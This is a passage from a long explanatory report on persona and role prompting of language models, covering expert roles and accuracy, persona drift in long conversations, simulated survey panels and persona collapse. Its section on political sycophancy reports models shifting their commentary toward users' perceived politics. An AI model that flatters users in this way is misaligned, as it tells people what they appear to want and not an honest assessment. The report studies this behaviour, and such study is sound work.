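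| Predicting what someone would say | The answer matches what the person or group really says | Their own statements, votes or survey replies, which the model has not seen |
| Building the best case for a view | People who hold the view accept the case as theirs and cannot easily improve it | An ideological Turing test, plus believers' ratings of its strength |
| Finding faults | The answer identifies real faults and raises few false alarms | Plans or papers whose faults are already known |

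A vivid voice does not count as success in any of these jobs. A critic that finds the one fatal error in a budget has succeeded even if it sounds nothing like an investor. The jobs can also conflict. A model that accurately predicts what Darwin would say will assert that the aether carries light, which is a failure if the user wanted physics. Most of the experiments concern the first job, where the case for a role is weakest.

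### Expert roles and right answers

By June 2023, a popular Reddit guide recommended opening prompts with "Act as a" and a role. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested whether roles help, using open-weight models from four families. They combined 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, with 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to natural science. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than the others.

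Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role separately for each question would have raised accuracy significantly. But with 162 roles attempting each four-option question, some role will often be right by luck. Their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than picking at random.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested whether the role itself matters or only the change in wording. They tried 162 personas on seven models, including GPT-4, and used 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as a control. Accuracy varied far more across the personas than across the paraphrases. On a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by almost 39 points between its best persona and its worst, a person with a fascist ideology.

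Expert personas had little advantage over using no persona, which ranked first across MMLU as a whole. The top-scoring expert in the matching field ranked above no persona in law, computer science and psychology, but not in health. However, a user has to pick an expert before seeing the scores, and the average law or technology expert ranked below no persona.

Some later results are more favourable to expert roles. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The most useful roles were those that another model had tailored to each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization rather than in history. Each step towards a narrower specialism came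 with a gain of 0.8 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from hints in the label, since the model that wrote it had read the question and was larger than several of the models that answered.

The same experiments showed that even irrelevant details in a role can lower accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models a name, or a line such as "Your favorite color is green", which should make no difference to a maths problem. In the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Their measure uses the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so chance exaggerates the drop, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Having the model answer without a role and then revise the answer in character reduced the effect only in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

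*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a minimal expert role and 66.3% with a long one. *Playing Pretend* (Basil and colleagues, Wharton School, December 2025) found no benefit from expert roles on very hard science questions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) summarises that result as about 30% accuracy with or without a physics expert role.

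Romanov and Niederer also list an exception, in which role-play raised accuracy on a reasoning test from 53.5% to 63.8%. The role may simply have led the model to write out more of its reasoning. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that every persona they tried, relevant to the task or not, improved the reasoning, coding and science scores of models trained on long written reasoning.

### What improves and what gets worse

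Exam marks miss a lot of what people want from an expert. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used 1,140 open questions across six domains, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. GPT-4o mini answered each one in four conditions. It had no role, a generic one ("You are an expert economist"), or one of 38 longer expert prompts, which the researchers selected either by textual similarity to the question or by letting a second model choose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the anonymised answers out of 5 on six qualities, four of which appear here with the overall average:

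| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Role chosen by similarity | Role chosen by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.78 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.38 |

The averages hardly differ because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel, but the balance depended on the question. When people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, the best role condition scored slightly higher than no role, averaging 4.40 against 4.38. When they wanted a concept explained, no role led by a much larger margin, averaging 4.44 against 4.33 for the generic expert, the next-best condition.

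Some of this trade-off was built into the longer role prompts. Xiao and colleagues wrote them to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so the answers predictably became harder to read. The answers also got longer, and an AI judge may rate long, jargon-heavy answers as deeper than they are.

A larger test on newer models found a bigger improvement and a bigger drawback. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from logged conversations in which users had assigned a role and asked for a piece of work. They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added requirements that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. An AI judge scored the responses for expert depth out of 5. With the role, GPT-5.4's score rose from 3.45 to 3.83 and the largest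 Qwen3.5 model's rose from 3.24 to 4.20, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge about depth, and the overall gain remained after adjusting for length.

However, all eight models were worse at following the explicit requirements with a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.4 met them in 78% of cases without a role and 58% with one. That is a serious drawback for anyone who needs a table with five columns or a summary under 200 words.

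One request was for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer addressed the shortage of septic cases in the data and included a warning that aggressive fluid treatment, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The role changed much more than the tone. But the model evidently had this information already, and Ji and colleagues did not test whether a plain request to cover the differences between these patients would have elicited it too.

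The answers in role also contained more specifics with no support in the prompt, mostly statistics and the names of institutions or other entities. This increase disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so it probably happened because a role makes the model elaborate. The user still has more invented detail to check. It is unclear whether the answers became more correct, because the effect was positive or negative depending on which AI judge scored them.

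### Why an expert voice adds no expertise

These results fit the account that a role prompt changes how much weight a model gives to each of the speakers it has learned to imitate. Experts write at length, use technical terms and state their conclusions firmly, so a model imitating one will tend to do the same, but it has no more facts to draw on than before. A role is also largely an instruction about format and manner, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions of that kind.

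In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model drafts an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a quarterly report. When given the role of a writing expert, the model added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, neither of which required new knowledge, and the email's score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. In another example, a small model without a role correctly worked out that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36, but it miscounted when given the role of a mathematician. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the role pushes a model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

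A role can raise measured accuracy without improving judgement. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models to decide whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or get emergency care. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. Both results would occur if the role made the model answer "emergency" more often without making it any better at telling patients apart.

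A user who wants that caution can ask for it directly, for example by telling the model to treat any possible stroke as an emergency. Adding an adjective to the role is an unreliable substitute. When Abdullahi and colleagues described the physician as "bold" or "cautious", the cautious version chose emergency care more often in some models and less often in others.

A role is more useful as shorthand for an audience or a set of criteria. "Review this as a safety inspector would" brings in concerns that the user may not be able to list. Naming the reader can have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts of the form "You are talking to a fireman" produced a small but statistically significant gain in accuracy over "You are a fireman".

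Anthropic's advice is similar. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a short role to focus the model's behaviour and tone. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) describes heavy role prompting as often unnecessary. It suggests replacing "You are a financial advisor" with a request for a portfolio analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, but gives no measurements comparing the two.

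### A sceptical actuary and a plain instruction

In an invented example, a delivery firm pays $300,000 a year to insure its vans against damage and theft. Its claims have averaged $200,000 a year over the past three years. A manager proposes to save $60,000 a year by dropping the policy and paying for losses directly, which would add $40,000 a year in administration costs.

Suppose the manager writes, "You are a sceptical actuary. What do you think of this plan?" The model will probably reply that three years is a short record, that rare large losses matter most, and that the firm should hold a reserve. These are good points, but they apply to almost any plan of this kind, so the manager can't tell from them whether this one is sound.

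The alternative is to ask the model, "List the assumptions that, if wrong, would reverse this conclusion, and work out how wrong each would have to be." Now the model has to use the figures, and the manager can check every step. The saving disappears if average claims rise above $260,000, which is 30% more than at present, or if a depot fire destroys $1.2 million worth of vans once every 20 years, which adds an average of $60,000 a year. Even at that rate, the firm would have about an 86% chance (0.95³) of seeing no fire in three years, so its clean record is weak evidence about the risk.

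The actuary role still has a use. The instruction covers assumptions in general, so a model might list fuel prices and staff turnover before fires. A manager who doesn't know what matters in insurance could first ask the actuary which risks to examine. It is probably best to put the resulting list into a fresh conversation without the role, because the models in Ji and colleagues' test followed instructions much worse when they had one.

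The model cannot learn from either prompt whether all the vans are in one depot. Such information often matters more than the wording of a request. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model criticised the actions of smaller AI agents, which then trained on its critiques. Removing the expert's private information about the task reduced the agents' success by 7.5% on average, while replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones reduced it much less. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of information, because the expert's private information included the correct actions, which people who ask for a critique can rarely provide.

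Examples of good answers can also help a lot. Romanov and Niederer cite a test in which 20 worked examples raised accuracy at classifying tissue images from 40% to 90%. No persona result in their review shows a gain nearly as large, though the tasks and models differ.

A workable rule follows from this:

- Use a plain instruction when you can say what a good answer must contain, and always when the question has a right answer that somebody could look up or calculate.
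- Supply documents when the answer depends on facts about your own case, or on what a particular person has written. Anthropic also recommends having the model quote the relevant passages before it starts the task.
- Add a role when you want a particular point of view, or when you don't know what someone in that position would look for. Keep it short and leave out names and other decoration.
- Ask a real person when the answer depends on something nobody has written down, or when you need their agreement. The depot manager knows where the vans are parked at night.

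## Writing the role and keeping the model in it

Suppose a town council plans to close its high street to cars. An official preparing for the public meeting wants to know how Marian Holt, who owns the hardware shop, will respond. Most of the other shopkeepers oppose the plan. Holt supports it, but she objects to the parking charge that would pay for it. The official could describe this invented shopkeeper to a model in six ways:

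| Form | What the official writes |
|---|---|
| Named person | You are Marian Holt. |
| Demographic label | You are a 61-year-old woman who owns a small shop in an English market town. |
| Archetype | You are the guardian of the old town. |
| Backstory | You took over your father's hardware shop in 1994. When the bypass opened, you lost a third of your customers. Last year a van hit your brother outside the shop. |
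| List of beliefs | You support closing the high street to cars. You oppose the parking charge. You want the council to allow deliveries until 10 a.m. |
| The person's own texts | Here are three letters that Marian Holt wrote to the local paper. Answer as she would. |

### What each form supplies

A name draws on whatever the model has learned about that person. The model has learned nothing about Holt, but it will still answer as her, and it can guess her sex, and perhaps her age and ethnicity, from the name. An obscure name therefore works much like a vague demographic label. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) used names to signal demographics in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, writing "Ms. Garcia" where other researchers write "a Hispanic woman".

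People most often put demographic details in persona prompts. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 such prompts, reports that these details made up 78 of the 150 pieces of information in them. When a prompt names a group, the model adds the group's usual opinions and manner, and sometimes a stereotype. Lutz and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but models playing Hispanic people wrote up to 10.5% of their self-descriptions and social media bios in another language. For every other ethnic group the figure was at most 0.8%.

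An archetype gives the model a temperament and a voice but no information about the high street. The model still has to choose a side, and a "guardian of the old town" sounds like somebody who resists change. A prompt template in *Measure what Matters* (2025) limits the archetype's influence by telling the model to treat it as a loose orientation. If the archetype conflicts with the character's life story, the model should follow the story, and if the story conflicts with the demographic facts, it should follow the facts. Anyone who mixes forms needs a rule like this, or the model will settle the conflicts in its own way.

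A backstory gives a character's circumstances and leaves the model to infer the opinions. Holt's story could lead to either opinion, since a shopkeeper who lost customers to a bypass might well dread losing the remaining traffic. Sometimes a model also writes the backstory. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) supplied people's answers to 65 survey items either as a list of questions and answers or as a life story that GPT-4o had written from them. A life story needs motives and causes that a questionnaire seldom records, so the model writing it has to invent some.

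The list of beliefs is the first form to include Holt's position. It omits her reasons, so the model will probably supply those of campaigners for car-free streets, such as cleaner air. The model may also give her the campaigners' opinions on subjects the list doesn't cover, and bring up all three beliefs whatever the question.

Her letters give the model her positions, reasons and wording together, and they shift the weights as the dissident nutritionist's page did. The model still has to extrapolate to subjects she never wrote about, and it may make her talk at a meeting the way she writes to a newspaper.

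For this job the official should use the letters if there are any. If there aren't, the official should use the list of beliefs, with a sentence of reasons for each. The accident is worth including because it explains why she supports the plan. The label "shop owner" mostly brings in the opinions of the other shopkeepers.

### Whether a description that works once will work again

Describing the same persona in different words can change a model's answers. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe somebody in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or open with a short mock interview in which the character gives these details. They combined each format with three ways of signalling ethnicity and gender, and tested the combinations on five open-weight models.

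The interview format and names led to fewer stereotyped descriptions and to survey answers closer to those of real Americans. Lutz and colleagues suspect that explicit labels lead models to draw on text about groups. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was worse at simulating people than OLMo-2 7B, which is about a tenth of its size.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, asked whether the effect of a persona attribute can be measured once and then relied on. They tested 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance, on seven pairs of small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version of it. The prompt described a person and a situation, and the model chose between answers A and B. The researchers then changed one attribute, left everything else alone, and measured the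 change in the log odds of A:

effect = log(P(A) / P(B)) with one value − log(P(A) / P(B)) with the other

In a made-up example, a risk-tolerant persona has a 60% chance of choosing A and a cautious one has a 30% chance, so the effect is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.3/0.7), or about 1.25. Log odds give more weight to changes near certainty. A move from 98% to 99% halves the chance of the other answer, so it counts for more than a move from 50% to 60%.

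Post-training changed these effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, its first stage strengthened the effects of 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict the effects after post-training from those before it. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number, while another gives each combination its own multiplier, which they call a gain. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. Separate gains did modestly but significantly better in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. In OLMo-3, the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds.

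So a pattern learned on some questions can predict the answers to others, but it seldom carried over to another model. Zhou and colleagues took the gains from one pair, rescaled them to suit another, and found that they predicted worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. A more flexible transfer method avoided making the predictions worse but didn't significantly improve them.

When the researchers reworded the prompt, fitting new gains also beat reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. The same happened in a version of the test that used only post-trained models. Reuse often worked when they changed only the worked examples in the prompt. These results come from small models choosing between two letters, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model writing paragraphs. They are still a good reason to recheck a role prompt after rewriting it or switching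 models.

The length of a persona description matters too. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a full personal profile, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. They measured this in base models, and the remaining effects were small enough for rounding errors to matter. Still, a user who adds a page of biography to enrich a character may well weaken the effect of the one belief the role-play was meant to explore.

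A model that reacts more strongly to a role may simulate it less accurately. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model on American survey questions, and in six of eight comparisons the version that responded more to personas matched the real answers less well. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one. Most of its disadvantage came from overconfidence, which the researchers could remove with a single adjustment that flattened its probabilities. The adjustment can't correct a mistake about which of two groups is more likely to say yes. On a separate set of survey questions, models got the direction of such differences right 57% to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

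### People whose views do not come as a package

Holt is an incongruous persona, the term Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) use in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* for a persona in which one trait makes another less likely. Their example is a political liberal who supports more military spending. Such combinations are common. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

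Liu and colleagues built personas from a demographic label and a stance, using Pew data to find which combinations were usual and which were not. Seven models wrote statements in the voice of each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. The table gives the share of statements that supported the assigned stance, averaged over the models:

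| Subject of the stance | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. Although the prompt stated the stance outright, about a quarter of the statements from politically unusual personas supported the opposite one. GPT-3.5, the best of the seven models, fell from 100% on the usual political combinations to 83.5% on the unusual ones. In terms of the weighted sum over personas, the word "liberal" raises the weight of many learned speakers who oppose military spending, and one sentence stating the opposite view doesn't always outweigh them.

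Those models are now old, but Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, study the same problem in newer, though still small, ones. One of their examples is a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. They gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters first-person backstories for real survey respondents and had the models predict each respondent's answers on seven topics. With the backstory alone, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time. Adding one question and answer as context raised this to between 29% and 35%.

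Chu and colleagues' own method, QuirkyMind, keeps the model fixed and trains small added modules over a simulated conversation, correcting the persona at each turn. It reached 38% to 41%. The gain was largest on politics, where Llama 3.1 rose from 13.8% to 48.4%. On religion, the same model fell from 19.2% to 18.5%.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with unusual people. All three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics before training, which suggests that they were giving the same stock answers for every respondent. The models were tested on different respondents from those used in training, but each topic had only twelve questions, so a model could improve by learning how people generally answer them. The averages also combine typical and atypical respondents. Still, with a backstory in the prompt, these models were wrong about individuals most of the time. The figures can't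 be compared with Liu and colleagues' percentages, because Liu's models only had to argue for a stance they had been given.

Nobody seems to have published the same test on the largest current models, which may well do better. In the meantime, the official can ask the simulated Holt about the car ban and the parking charge before asking anything subtler. If she opposes the ban, the model has followed the label rather than the list.

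### How a role fades

A model may not stay in character throughout a conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about itself in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan, in others.

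The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined, and their measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model without a role. Most of these measures fell faster when the user wanted help with tasks. Even the longest conversations fitted comfortably within the models' limits on text length, so the models had not simply lost the role description. A long working session with a simulated critic also involves help with tasks, so by the end the model may be responding as the Assistant instead of the critic.

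Other evidence on where drift occurs is mixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues found that the default Assistant persona drifted mostly in conversations about philosophy and therapy and was generally stable in coding conversations. But *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in long coding sessions for 17 of 23 frontier models. Lu and colleagues measured the model's activations, while *ContextEcho* measured its manner of answering. In the coding sessions, compressing the earlier conversation didn't reliably undo the drift, but a short anchoring prompt restored the Assistant's manner in every model.

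*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several such reminders. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Every four messages, four judge models rated the student on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. With no reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, even though the description stayed in the system prompt.

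Repeating the whole description at intervals slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. Intervening only after the character had visibly drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The most effective method used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the starting point and write a specific correction, which slowed the decline by 87%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the correcting model worked from ratings of the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. Still, a user can easily write a correction such as "you have been too organised in the last few answers", which is shorter than the full description.

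Each reminder in the study applied to one reply and then disappeared from the conversation. Scores tended to fall by about five points in the stretches without a reminder. A user who wants the role to last will probably have to keep correcting the model.

### When the character disappears without notice

A persona can also fail suddenly. In February 2026 Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could message its user. It had just received a series of "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for work. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports that the failure never occurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation. This result cast doubt on Fraile Navarro's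 initial suspicion that the repetition had worn the persona away.

The fault was in the software around the model, which sent Paul's description on the first turn of a session but left it out of every later turn, although the conversation itself remained. In Fraile Navarro's experiment, none of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the description on every turn, compared with 37 of 40 when it sent the description only on the first. Even with a single heartbeat, all ten sessions failed.

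The persona survived the loss of its description in all 20 sessions where the earlier exchange was a conversation with a person and rich in details about Paul. This is roughly what one would expect if the model infers who is speaking from all the text in its context. A chat with a friend suggests that Paul is speaking, whereas an automatic status check suggests a software assistant. Fraile Navarro could not fully separate the effect of the automation from that of the lack of personal content, so either might have caused the persona to disappear.

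Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted them. When the user then asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the categories after the raters disagreed about borderline replies, but the original categories gave nearly the same result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

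The experiments used one model and one software set-up. Anyone building an agent can fix this kind of failure by sending the role with every request. A user can catch it by asking the character who it is, but that won't catch the kind Leins and colleagues measured, in which the description stays in place while the behaviour it describes fades.

### How often the persona decides anything

A model can stay in character and still make the choices it would have made without the role. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping 40 stories and scripts partway through and letting models play the characters from there. Each character had a card covering personality, manner of speaking, relationships, private knowledge and the limits of its abilities, along with goals and memories. At every consequential choice, the researchers removed the persona, kept the character's name,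 location and factual memories, and had the model choose again.

Six models produced 3,846 of these decision points. A judge model placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line by force, theft or deception. It also read the persona and named the steps that would suit the character. In about three-quarters of cases, the action the model chose without the persona already suited the character. Adding the persona moved the action to a different, suitable step in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. When the action chosen without the persona didn't suit the character, adding the persona produced a suitable one 54% to 68% of the time in five of the models and 36% of the time in Gemini 3.7 Flash.

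When the two differed, the default was more often the cautious one. The effect on the stories was large. The central tension was resolved in 39 of the 40 original scripts, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill. In one script, a secretary can save her cousin by accepting a deal. She accepts in the original, but in the replays by all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

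Across all the characters, interview scores had almost no relation to how often the persona changed a decision. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She said so at every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for her traits, but at a point that called for force she backed down, as the model did without her persona.

The experiment probably understates what personas do, because the model without the persona could still read everything the character had done so far, and much of that came from the persona. The experiment also counts a character as unchanged if it presses on for a different reason or in different words. And the characters did not always hold back. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 79% to 87% of the time in five models and 64% in GPT-5.5. But a user who wants to know what a rival or a protester will do should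 be wary of an answer in which every character waits. If Holt's letters suggest that she would walk out of the meeting, the official may have to ask specifically what happens if she does.

### The user's own politics

The user also affects the answer, because models tend to be sycophantic and shift towards what they take the user to believe. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether giving the model its own political persona protects against this. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides, such as one on air quality rules that brought in investment but raised costs for manufacturers. Models commented on the items, and three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

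Without a role, all 13 models shifted in response to a profile of the user, even when the user expressed no opinion. The most responsive models moved up to 9 points to the right for conservative users and up to 7 points to the left for progressive ones. The profiles gave clear political cues, with one describing an older, Republican-aligned group. Stated opinions also moved most models, but the models that reacted most to a profile tended to react least to an opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated view.

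Fu and colleagues then gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona explained roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in how far left or right the comments scored, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's profile or opinion moved them. A simulated conservative starts further to the right, but a progressive user moves it left about as far as they would move the Assistant.

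These were single replies, and Fu and colleagues think the pull might be stronger in a longer conversation. The official preparing for the meeting should therefore not mention working for the council or wanting the plan to pass, and should use a chat without a saved profile. Otherwise the simulated Holt may be more agreeable about the parking charge than she will be in person.

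## Using a panel of personas to find other perspectives

The official preparing for the public meeting may also want to know what the rest of the town thinks. A model can play a hundred residents as easily as it plays Marian Holt, so the official could write a hundred short descriptions, put the same question to each character and count the answers. The official can treat the result as a survey only if the simulated residents differ from each other about as much as real residents do, and over the same things.

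### Simulated survey respondents

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Out of One, Many* and called the simulated respondents a silicon sample. According to *S²-MAS* (2026), they gave GPT-3 backstories made of sociodemographic details and compared each simulated subgroup's answers with those of real survey samples. On the persona account this sounds promising, since a researcher could question many kinds of people without having to find them. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT personas in the same way in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* and warned of the method's "perils".

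When a prompt gives only a few demographic details, the model has to fill in most of the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, replaced the backstory with a long interview. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that ranged from the person's life story to their views on race and policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate them.

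The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated 81% of their answers. The simulations matched 69% of the original answers. Dividing 69% by 81% gives the headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves at reproducing the original answers.

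That sounds better than it is, because many survey questions have one very popular answer. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, removed 27 questions that resembled the interview too closely, and compared several ways of predicting each person's answers:

| Source of the prediction | Share of the person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
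| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always predicting the most common answer, without simulating anybody, would score about 75% on the measure behind the headline 85%. That leaves about 20 points to gain before a prediction is as good as the person's own second attempt. Giving the model demographics gains about one of those points, giving it the interview gains about ten, and giving it the interview with survey answers gains between 13 and 14. So a researcher learns hardly anything about individuals from the original form of the silicon sample, which uses a demographic sketch for each respondent, even with a frontier model.

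### What the interviews contributed

The interview is useful partly because the model can find answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues found that the transcripts contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and that the answer to about four in ten could be inferred more or less directly. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The participants' way of talking mattered little, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when a model reduced the transcripts to bullet points. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of conversation gave almost as much accuracy as two hours.

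Survey answers can work about as well as interviews for simulating a person. In the 2024 version of the paper, simulations built from interviews did better than those built from the person's other survey answers, but that advantage disappeared in the revision. Interviews did better on work, religion and class, and survey answers did better on attitudes.

The extra detail also made each simulation more specific to its participant. With demographics alone, a simulated participant agreed with a simulation of a generic respondent 75% of the time and with the actual participant 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%. In the terms used earlier, the demographic prompt barely moves the weights away from a generic respondent.

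Other tests are less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that simulations of real individuals gave answers that correlated with those people's own at only 0.20 on average. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no individual to imitate. Correlation is a stricter test than the share of matching answers, because a simulation gets no credit for giving the most common answer. Smaller models also gain less from background information. In *A Benchmark for Zero-Shot Belief Inference in Large Language Models*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models predict whether users of a debating website agreed with a statement. On a measure where guessing scores about 50, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, and 57.8 with demographics and the user's earlier opinions.

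Richer descriptions did not improve predictions of behaviour. Park and colleagues' participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice, and the simulated players stayed closer than people do to the choices that earned the most. A panel may therefore help predict whether residents approve of a parking charge but be wrong about whether they will pay it.

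Several of the researchers have since co-founded companies that build such simulations, but they report the failures as well as the successes and don't claim that simulated respondents can replace people.

### Whether the panel spreads out as people do

A panel could get most people roughly right and still omit everybody unusual. Persona collapse is the tendency of many differently described personas to give a narrow, clustered set of answers. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

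The researchers listed 26 attributes, including age, occupation, religion, politics, medical history and hobbies, and combined them at random to make 2,000 personas. After removing incomplete or impossible ones, such as a five-year-old accountant, they had 1,144. Eight models, four general-purpose and four with extra training for role-play, played every persona. As each persona, the models rated 44 statements in a personality test from 1 to 5, judged 131 moral dilemmas on a similar scale, and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had answers to the personality test from 2,058 real Americans.

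Each person's 44 ratings can be treated as a point in a 44-dimensional space, where people who answer alike are close together. Xiao and colleagues compared the simulated cloud of points with the human one in three ways.

**Coverage** measures how much of the human range the panel reaches. The researchers drew a neighbourhood around each real person, just wide enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person.

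**Uniformity** measures how evenly the panel spreads over the region it occupies. It compares the distance from random locations to the nearest persona with the distance from each persona to its nearest neighbor. When the personas form tight clusters, the first distance is large and the second is small. The score is the first distance divided by the sum of the two, so it is around 0.5 for randomly scattered personas and near 1 for tightly clustered ones.

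**Complexity** estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring personas differ. It detects a failure that coverage misses, because personas along a single curve could be close to most real people while varying in only one respect, such as boldness.

These are the results for the human sample and five of the models:

| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity score | Complexity | Effective number of answers |
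|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
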